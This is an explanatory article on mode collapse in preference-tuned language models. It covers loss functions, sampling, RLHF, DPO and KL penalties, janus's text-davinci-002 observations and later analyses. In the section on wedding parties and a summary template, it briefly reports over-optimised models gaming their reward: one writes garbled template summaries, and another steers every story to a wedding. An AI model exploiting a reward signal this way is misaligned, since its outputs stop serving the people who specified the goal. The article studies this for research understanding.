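# Mode collapse in RLHF-tuned language models and access to the pretrained world model

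## Pretraining, preference tuning and sampling

A language model shows mode collapse when its outputs concentrate on a few of the acceptable answers. People usually use the term when comparing two versions of one model. The base model comes out of pretraining, in which developers train it only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of existing text. The tuned model is the same network after post-training, the further training meant to make it a useful assistant. Predicting arbitrary text well requires a lot of information about the world that produced it, and "world model" is a name for the ability to predict what would come next in any text, with the right uncertainty.

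*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, compares how a base model and a post-trained model continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs contain the fact, but they differ in the kind of document the model goes on to write.

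### What the pretraining loss rewards

At every position in a training text the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. This is zero if the model gave that token probability 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to bring down the sum of these losses over the text:

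$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big]$$

Suppose that in the training text the phrase "the coin came up" precedes "heads" 70 per cent of the time and "tails" 30 per cent. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms), which is the lowest possible. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69. Giving the likelier word almost all the probability, 0.99, raises the loss to 1.39, more than twice the minimum, because the loss is 4.6 in the three cases out of ten where "tails" comes next.

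The average loss is the sum of a fixed amount, set by how unpredictable the text is, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's distribution from the text's. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

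However, the model learns to match what people write, whether or not it is true. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good predictor of text has to represent it, but nobody wants an assistant that asserts it in half of its answers on the subject. This is a fair part of why developers do not stop at pretraining.

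### One prompt, many answers

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Suppose a prompt asks for a name for a black cat. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Midnight" as the first token, and then a probability of 0.8 to ending the answer there, the answer "Midnight" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The other 0.6 is spread over other names and longer answers. The model therefore assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and each reply is one draw from that distribution.

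Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. For answers with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose a prompt asks a model to flip a coin and answer only "heads" or "tails". A model that gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent has an output entropy of 1 bit, while one that gives heads 99 per cent and tails 1 per cent has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. Both models can produce either answer, and nobody could tell them apart from one reply of "heads". Over a hundred replies, however, the first model gives tails about fifty times and the second about once.

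A model asked for the capital of France should have an entropy close to zero. Low entropy becomes a problem when several answers would be acceptable or when the right answer depends on chance.

### Temperature and nucleus sampling

The text a user reads depends on both the model's distribution and the sampler, the rule that picks each next token. The simplest rule draws every token with exactly the probability the model gave it. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that this made GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, drift into nonsense. They blame an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together turn up too often. The most probable text isn't typical of what people write either. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, repeated the name of one Mexican university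 over and over in their example.

Temperature offers a compromise. The model computes a raw score $u_i$ for each token, and the sampler divides these scores by the temperature $t$ before it turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 turns a 70/30 split into roughly 84/16, and a temperature of 2 turns it into roughly 60/40. As $t$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Lower temperatures tend to make text better but less varied, a trade-off that Holtzman and colleagues cite from earlier studies.

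They proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p. At each step the sampler keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others and rescales what remains. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and p set to 0.9, the last token is discarded. The set grows where many continuations are plausible and shrinks where few are. For some years it was unclear why this works so well. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical reason in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proving that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability.

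A sampler can narrow outputs by itself. With p at 0.95, nucleus sampling applied to the 99/1 coin never gives tails, although the model still assigns tails a probability of 1 per cent. A temperature of 2 would raise tails to about 9 per cent, but in a longer answer it would also raise other unlikely tokens, including those in the unreliable tail of the distribution. A fair comparison of a base model with a tuned one therefore requires using the same sampler for both or reading the probabilities directly.

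### Imitation and human preference

The classic recipe for post-training comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of its base model GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came first. The contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but developers normally leave the prompt out of it so that the model learns to write replies and not users' questions. The model is still learning to match a distribution of text, but that text is now a small collection of approved answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained on theirs for 16 passes. The loss on held-out examples stopped improving after the first pass, but further passes still raised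 human ratings of the model's answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using scores for whole answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The reward model assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If one answer scores a point higher, the chance that a person prefers it is 73 per cent. The contractors agreed with one another in about 73 per cent of comparisons, so the single score summarises the preferences of people who often disagreed.

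In the last step, the model writes answers to about 31,000 prompts that have no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rewarding each answer separately, regardless of the model's other answers, is a real change from pretraining. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as taking models beyond modelling the distribution of their training data, towards outputs that people rate more highly. RLHF achieved this with InstructGPT, as the contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

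### The KL penalty

Pushed far enough, the model would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to score highest, including text of a kind on which those scores mean little. So developers add a penalty. In words, the aim is to find the model whose answers earn the highest average reward, after subtracting a charge for how far its distribution has moved from that of a fixed reference model:

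$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to it and a small $\beta$ allows strong optimisation of the reward.

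In the coin example, suppose the reference model gives heads and tails equal probability, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A model that keeps these probabilities has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty. A model that moves to 99% heads has an expected reward of 0.99 and a penalty of 0.64β. Its total is 0.93 when β is 0.1, which is better than 0.5, but only 0.35 when β is 1. The objective also has an exact solution, which can be used to calculate how much narrowing a given β allows.

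The designers of these methods knew of the danger. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the model near the text on which the reward model is accurate, preserves diversity and prevents "mode-collapse to single high-reward answers". How well it preserves diversity is an empirical question. But the reference model in the formula is normally the SFT model, not the base model, so the penalty does not protect anything that SFT has already removed.

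### DPO and verifiable rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but needs no separate reward model, because Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward can be expressed through the tuned model's own probabilities. The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. DPO also needs less compute because training involves no sampling from the model. In *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), DPO took about 4 hours on one machine, while PPO took about 28 hours on two and scored slightly lower.

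Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no human feedback. Lambert and colleagues, who named the method, replaced the reward model, which is trained on human ratings, with a program that checks the answer. They used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known solutions and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer none. They kept the KL penalty, but according to Lambert, many developers of later reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) have dropped it, and RLVR runs may go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. If a model's outputs become less varied during such a run, it is not because the run rewards what human raters prefer.

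Most assistants have been through several of these stages. Tülu 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and its developers published the model after each stage so that others can check where a change appears. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with SFT, then RLVR, then SFT again on about 800,000 examples, then a final round that mixed checkable rewards with reward models. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and merging their skills into one. "RLHF-tuned" is therefore a loose label, and a difference between a base model and a finished assistant is not enough to show that RLHF caused it.

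### Narrow outputs, lost knowledge and self-reports

Suppose that a base model, asked to flip a coin, gives heads and tails equally often, and that its tuned version gives heads 99 times in 100. This narrowing of outputs does not show that the tuned model has lost the information that coins are fair. It may well answer one half when asked for the probability of heads, and a differently worded prompt may bring the tails back. The count of heads also does not show whether the model still predicts even odds for coin flips in somebody else's story, or whether its calibration has suffered, meaning the agreement between the probability it gives an answer and how often that answer is right.

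If a user asks the tuned model why it chose heads, or whether it could as easily have chosen tails, the reply is also an output of that model. Training may have made the reply uniform, but its consistency across samples doesn't show whether it is true. To test such a self-report, an experimenter needs independent evidence of what happened inside the model when it produced "heads".

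## What mode collapse is and how it was first described

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images or other data and a second learns to tell them from real examples. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), which applies the term to language models, explains that a collapsed GAN keeps producing a limited set of outputs. Any one of those outputs may look fine, so scoring outputs one at a time cannot reveal a collapse, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out for language models.

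The term caught on for language models after November 2022, when janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post used the term for "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns" in text-davinci-002, a tuned model that OpenAI offered to developers. Janus compared it with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. OpenAI's interface displayed token probabilities, so janus could examine those as well as samples.

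### Stock answers, recurring endings and the number 97

The first example was the question "Are bugs real?" At a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that the question has no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves. Most tokens in the reply had a very high probability, often above 99 per cent. The question "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same template, while davinci's continuations varied widely. At first janus suspected that the tuning data had taught the model a polite, inclusive way to answer controversial questions, and that the question about bugs was similar enough to trigger the same response.

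The screenshots made this example look more extreme than it was. A reader who repeated the test with only the question found that 38 per cent of replies began with "Yes", 36 per cent began with "There" (usually "There is no simple answer") and 12 per cent stated that bugs are real. These three openings still covered 86 per cent of the replies. A request to answer clearly and concisely brought the share of straight answers above 95 per cent.

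Mode collapse was harder to explain in fiction. janus gave text-davinci-002 the start of a "greentext", a story told in short lines in the style of the message board 4chan, whose narrator was a lawyer acting for Google's chatbot LaMDA. In sample after sample, the narrator left early in the story. The same thing happened when janus restarted the story from a slightly later point, with small differences in whether the Google employee was disappointed or relieved. OpenAI's tuning data probably contained few stories of this kind, so janus concluded that the collapse had spread to formats far from those used in tuning.

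The best-known example is choosing a random number. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 clearly preferred 97. This top choice usually stayed the same after small changes in wording, but entirely different prompts often changed it, typically to 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10 to 70 per cent. text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's.

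People are poor at picking numbers at random, so a model that predicts their answers well should be biased too. janus removed this complication by writing prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. On these prompts, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. A good predictor of fair dice would not do this, and it is hard to see why a human rater would reward it.

With one prompt, which looked like a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 did produce a fairly flat distribution over the numbers, more even than davinci's. The distribution was much less even when the same code appeared inside a chat format. Collapse therefore depended on the kind of document the model was continuing. It was most likely in questions and instructions, and in texts where the model could repeat something from the prompt. Context also mattered in *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), where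 RLHF models concentrated their probability mainly when continuing text they had written themselves.

For janus, the important change was in how a prompt affects the output. A prompt given to a base model is compatible with many situations, and each sample fills in the missing facts differently, so a few samples soon describe incompatible worlds. Text-davinci-002 often gave a tiny probability to continuations that fitted the prompt well, even when they were accurate and harmless. This led janus to ask whether it still made sense to read the model's outputs as probabilities, a question the examples cannot settle.

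### Attractors

Some of the collapsed outputs largely returned even after they were edited. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, janus changed a word near the beginning of the reply about bugs and let the model continue from there. The new text fit the changed word but ended almost the same way. After a larger edit, the reply included the claim that some people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance, but it still ended with exactly the same sentence, saying that it is up to the individual to decide.

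janus called endings like these attractors, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems for states that a system returns to after a disturbance. After several edits, one reply avoided them and stated that bugs are probably real, but the model still gave very high probabilities to most of the reply's tokens. janus found no such attractors in davinci, even at low temperatures. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* later reported attractor states in tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2.

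The post also suggested that this behaviour resembles an agent pursuing a goal. One reader objected that the middle of the reply did nothing to bring about its ending. If the model were steering towards a conclusion, the earlier sentences should have supported it. In these examples, editing a sentence changed the text around it but the stock ending still followed, as it also would if the model had memorised a template.

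### Why janus ruled out low temperature

Raising the temperature did not undo mode collapse when janus tried it on the bugs question. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon became incoherent, but they still followed the template until the first nonsense token. This suggests that tuning does more than mimic a lower temperature.

For example, suppose that the template's next token has a probability of 99 per cent, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99 per cent, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01 per cent. The table gives each group's total probability after the sampler changes the temperature.

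| Temperature | Template token | Ten sensible alternatives | 50,000 nonsensical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 91% | 7% | 3% |
| 1.9 | 39% | 10% | 51% |

The nonsensical tokens are so numerous that, as the temperature rises, they overtake the sensible ones before the sensible ones become common. This would not happen if tuning had only multiplied all of the base model's scores by a constant. If the constant were 3, for instance, a temperature of 3 would restore the base model's distribution exactly, and lower temperatures would give more cautious text than the base model's. The samples at temperature 1.9 were already less coherent than ordinary text but still followed the template.

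The random-number results support the same conclusion, because changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens and so could not turn a preference for 42 into one for 97. janus also considered removing any token with an extremely high probability, but this fails because some tokens should have one, such as the second half of a word. Undoing the collapse would require knowing what the probabilities should be. However, most of the highest-probability alternatives were still reasonable words, so tuning had not completely scrambled their order.

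Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, thought janus was overstating the difference. In his reply to the post, he suggested that fine-tuning largely teaches a model to stick to its temperature-0 answer, since that answer is the most likely to be correct or reasonable. This habit would carry over to unfamiliar prompts such as the greentext without any deeper change in how the model works. He acknowledged that tuning must do something slightly more sophisticated than scaling up the scores, because tuned models avoid some of the faults of temperature-0 text. His account explains well why the behavior spread to new formats, but it doesn't explain the preference for 97, which was not davinci's first choice.

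### The correction

The post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Within two weeks, janus learned from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus shortened the title, put a correction at the top and left the rest as it was, asking readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever janus had blamed RLHF.

The mistake was widespread. OpenAI called text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model in its documentation, and the InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, describes RLHF. OpenAI did mention in a side note on its blog that the models it offered were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method that used the same human feedback data. janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them corrected the assumption. The behaviour also seemed to confirm it, because reinforcement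 learning would be expected to make a model confident in one outcome.

OpenAI's index of its models, published later that month, called the method FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". Human labellers rated answers for overall quality, and OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate the answers that scored 7 out of 7, along with human-written examples. The next model, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, written when that model came out, describes the same difference between the two models.

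So a model can collapse without reinforcement learning in its own last stage of training. It is less clear whether RLHF contributed indirectly. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, told janus that the rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those earlier models were trained with RLHF and gave the same stock answers, text-davinci-002 may have learned the collapse from them. OpenAI did not say how it had trained the earlier models.

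The two methods are also more alike than their names suggest. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that fine-tuning on samples chosen for high reward is essentially the same as making the reinforcement-learning update directly. Both make highly rated answers more likely, and neither rewards the model for producing a range of them. But FeedME trains on a fixed set of answers, whereas RLHF trains on new answers that the model generates as it learns, so any preference it develops can shape its later training data.

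### Comparing the models

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (March 2023), another post from Conjecture, compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 with their base model, code-davinci-002. janus had used the older davinci for comparison, but reported that the two base models usually gave similar random numbers. The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, the RLHF model. On a differently worded request for a random number, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. Across four prompts, two of them imitating a computer session, no model consistently gave the most varied output.

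In the post, davinci also produced the greentext ending. At a temperature of 0.3, the narrator left in six of ten continuations, and three others repeated endlessly. This only somewhat weakens the greentext as evidence that tuning caused the collapse, because such a low temperature also concentrates a base model's outputs.

The post attributed the results to the KL penalty, which RLHF normally has and ordinary fine-tuning does not. A small KL divergence between two models limits how far their entropies can differ, so the penalty should stop RLHF from narrowing the outputs very much. But the penalty cannot protect variety that SFT has already removed, and the post also said that its mathematical bound might be too loose to matter in practice.

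The evidence was also thin because the tests covered a handful of prompts, nearly all about random numbers, and OpenAI's interface did not show the probabilities of all tokens. OpenAI had also warned that its models might differ in their training data, so comparing two of them could not isolate the effect of the fine-tuning method. The post acknowledged, citing a report OpenAI had just released, that RLHF had lowered the entropy of GPT-4's answers and worsened its calibration. It concluded that the phenomenon was less clear-cut than people believed and that there was no strong argument that RLHF causes more collapse than other fine-tuning.

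A commenter objected to the measure because the entropy of the next token can stay high even when every story ends in the same place, much as a chess grandmaster facing a weak player has many good moves that all lead to a win. The commenter had found text-davinci-003 far narrower than text-davinci-002 at writing poetry, including Japanese verse. The post's author had tried to measure similarity of meaning between whole outputs, but the tool rated similar texts as far apart. Others saw less of a difference between the two models, and a participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* called it modest, citing direct comparisons on similar tasks. Settling the question required models with a saved copy from each stage of training, which later studies used.

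### Wedding parties and a summary template

Two older, more extreme cases did involve reinforcement learning. In both, training kept raising the reward long after the reward had stopped tracking what people wanted, a failure known as over-optimisation.

One of them comes from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which studied RLHF for summarising Reddit posts. An appendix includes samples from a model whose training went too far. According to janus, the model wrote every summary to the same odd template, with misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise". No reader would prefer these summaries, so the model wasn't repeating itself because it had found a good answer.

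Christiano told janus about the other case, which happened while he was at OpenAI. The team accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward for positive sentiment, and whatever the prompt, the story ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the current story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. This is an anecdote, and Christiano said the team used only prompts from a collection of fiction.

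janus noted that text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different prompts, while this model had one for all of them, and guessed that separate attractors merge as optimisation continues. Christiano gave a simpler explanation. The quality of an answer depends on the question, so training for good answers leads to different outputs for different prompts. The sentiment reward took no account of the prompt, and its weak predictor was probably surer about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding was therefore the best ending for any story. On this account, the number of attractors depends on what the reward measures as well as on how hard training pushes.

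### Is collapse a fault?

Christiano also questioned whether the narrowing was a mistake. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model's probability for it is 80 per cent. A base model that imitates the range of possible answers might say "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" 20 per cent of the time. An assistant should say "probably" every time. If the 80 per cent is accurate, the base model's answer is right in only 68 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the user learns nothing about the uncertainty. Casper and colleagues repeat the argument using 90 per cent and conclude that collapse can help or harm, depending on the case.

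The argument works for questions with one true answer. It does not justify preferring 97 or telling one story repeatedly, and Christiano did not claim that it does. He traced such cases to a limitation of the reward model, which scores one answer at a time and so cannot detect when a thousand users have received the same one. People do care about this, since many copies of a model run at once. He thought RLHF could in principle teach a model to randomise sensibly, but might need orders of magnitude more human labels. He suggested that OpenAI offer both kinds of model.

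Hubinger and colleagues saw a possible safety benefit in mode collapse when they considered using a language model to predict what human researchers would write. Pretraining penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to something a person wrote, and much less for putting some probability on text that nobody would write. Base models therefore produce a wide range of outputs, including some that no person would write. RLHF discourages outputs that people would not approve of but does not require the model to cover everything that people say. The resulting model is narrower, and it might be a safer predictor if it rarely produces text unlike a human's. They also treated collapse as a warning, because in theory RLHF with a KL penalty should preserve more variety, and a model that departs from the theory here may also do so in other ways.

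Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, takes a less favourable view. His *Generative AI mode collapse* lists the drawbacks: prose that all sounds alike, models that steer every poem towards rhyme, and little benefit from sampling several answers to find a correct one. Researchers who use a model to simulate the opinions of a varied population also lose that variety. He argues that the problem persists because tuning immediately improves the typical answer, while the loss of variety is visible only across many outputs.

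In reply to janus, Gwern also proposed an explanation. Text on the internet comes from countless writers, so a base model has to infer from the prompt which kind of writer it is imitating. Its outputs vary partly because it is uncertain about this. RLHF rewards the model by a single standard, a blend of all the raters' preferences. The model no longer has to infer who is speaking, because it is always the same agreeable, evasive assistant. It therefore gives the same reply each time to a prompt such as "Are bugs real?"

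This would explain why the Python prompt worked. A Python session looks much the same whoever is typing, so settling on one character changes little, and the program's output stays random. But a die roll should stay random too, and text-davinci-002 did not reproduce that randomness. Another reader doubted that any conversational goal could make 97 the best random number. Gwern's account fits the stock answers and the uniform style better than it fits the random-number results.

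It also suggested, as a remedy, labelling each judgement in the training data with the rater who made it. If a hundred raters had each rolled a die before naming a number, a model asked to answer as rater 101, who was not in the training data, would have no memorised answer and should draw from the whole range. Each new sample could use a new imaginary rater. This proposal addresses uncertainty about the speaker, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective of maximising average reward, which would favour a single answer even with only one rater.

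## Why preference optimisation narrows the output distribution

The exact solution of the RLHF objective (reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model) shows how narrow a perfectly trained model's output distribution would be.

### The optimum and a worked example

For a single prompt, let $r(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the reference model and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the model in training. The best possible $\pi$ multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

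$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z$ is the sum of these products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective, most of the terms cancel:

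$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when that divergence is zero, which means that $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the base model, which is also the reference model. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, so B is nearly as good as A, while C is mediocre. At β = 0.1 the multipliers are $e^{10}$, $e^{9}$ and $e^{5}$. The table gives the optimum for three values of β.

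| | A (reward 1.0) | B (reward 0.9) | C (reward 0.5) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 bits |
| β = 1 | 56% | 30% | 14% | 1.38 bits |
| β = 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 0.2% | 0.70 bits |
| β = 0.02 | 99.6% | 0.4% | about 0 | 0.04 bits |

At β = 0.02, B has almost disappeared, although it is 90 per cent as good as A. This happens even though the reward model is accurate and the optimiser has found the exact maximum.

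Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

A fixed difference in reward therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which grows exponentially with 1/β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) builds its argument on this equation. If two answers have the same reference probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, makes the higher-reward answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. The factor depends only on the ratio of the reward difference to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

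Under the same formula, every answer that the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the formula and concludes from this that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. But at β = 0.02, answer C would appear only about once in 180 billion replies.

However, lowering β does not always narrow the distribution. If A and B swap rewards, so that the rarer answer, B, has the higher reward, the two are equally likely at a β of about 0.2. A is more common above that value because it was more likely under the base model, and B is more common below it. GX-Chen and colleagues see β's real role as setting the balance between answers with a higher reward and answers that were already likely under the reference model.

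### Equal rewards

If A, B and C all have the same reward, the reward term in the ratio is zero, and the answers stay in the proportion 5:3:2 at any β. This case matters for RLVR, in which every correct answer usually earns the same reward. As β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong answer does too, but the correct answers keep their relative probabilities, so one that was a thousand times rarer than another in the base model is still a thousand times rarer. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, because it is the base model with the wrong answers removed.

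GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. But calling both this and the unequal-reward case "collapse" obscures a difference between them. With unequal rewards, training removes B, a good answer that the base model gave fairly often, whereas with equal rewards, it fails to promote good answers that were rare to begin with.

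Many developers of reasoning models drop the KL penalty. A model that always repeats one correct answer gets the same average reward as one that produces all the correct answers, and Dymetman points out that without the penalty, the objective favours neither.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. If $p$ is the target distribution and $\pi$ the model, the two directions are:

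$$\text{forward: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\Big] \qquad \text{reverse: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\Big]$$

Forward KL is large when the model gives very low probability to outputs that are common in the target, while reverse KL is large when the model produces outputs that are very unlikely under the target. Pretraining and SFT minimise forward KL. RLHF normally uses reverse KL for its penalty, and by the identity above, maximising the whole objective also minimises the reverse KL to $\pi^*$.

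When a model is flexible enough to match its target distribution, the shape of that target matters more for mode collapse than the choice between reverse and forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the textbook labels for reverse KL ("mode-seeking") and forward KL ("mass-covering") describe models too simple to match the target. For example, a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks sits on one peak under reverse KL and stretches across both under forward KL. A flexible model can reproduce both peaks, so fully minimising either divergence gives the same result.

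They also worked out what happens if developers replace the usual penalty with a forward one. The optimum is then

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the worked example this gives 78, 18 and 3.5 per cent at β = 0.1, and 94, 5 and 0.8 per cent at β = 0.02. Equal rewards again leave the answers at 5:3:2. So the forward penalty narrows the outputs less at the same β but still concentrates them on A. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL as a way to keep RLVR models diverse, and the example leaves some room for that view. Swapping the direction while keeping a very small β would not help much, though.

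Filtering answers and then imitating the good ones, as OpenAI did with FeedME, can also narrow the output distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues describe such methods as approximating a high-reward target distribution by selection and then minimising the forward KL divergence to it. Even if the imitation is perfect, the model cannot be more varied than the answers that passed the filter.

### Changing the target: MARA

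When the target distribution is too narrow, changing the rewards can widen it, as GX-Chen and colleagues do with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Among the answers above a chosen quality threshold, MARA picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor. Every other answer above the threshold receives the anchor's reward plus a bonus for being rarer, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the anchor's reference probability to its own. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

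In the worked example, with β at 0.1 and the threshold at 0.9, A is the anchor and B's reward rises from 0.9 to 1.05. The optimum then gives A and B 49.9 per cent each and C about 0.1 per cent.

The simplest test used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, which received a reward of 1 for producing either "1" or "2" in the right format. With ordinary training, all but one run settled on a single answer, usually "1", which the model had favoured at the start. With MARA, many runs learned to give both answers about equally often while still using the correct format.

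Results on open-ended chat were less clear. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward model and counted how many functionally different answers it gave to each test prompt. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.88 and 3.96 after two ordinary reinforcement-learning methods, and 4.14 and 4.62 after the two versions of MARA. The standard errors were about 0.25, and only the last figure differs from the starting average by more than that. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 under every method, including MARA, while variety in wording rose. This might be because MARA calculates its bonus from the probability of an exact text, so a rare phrasing of a common idea can get the bonus as easily as a rare idea.

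In a third test, a drug-design model found slightly more high-scoring molecules with MARA (for example, 6,834 against 6,569), but their structures were about as varied as without it.

### Collapse among equally good answers

In the test with "1" and "2", the output distribution narrowed more than the formula for the optimum predicts. Both answers earned the same reward, so a perfectly trained model would have kept them in their original proportions. Some runs instead settled on "2", even though it was initially the less likely answer.

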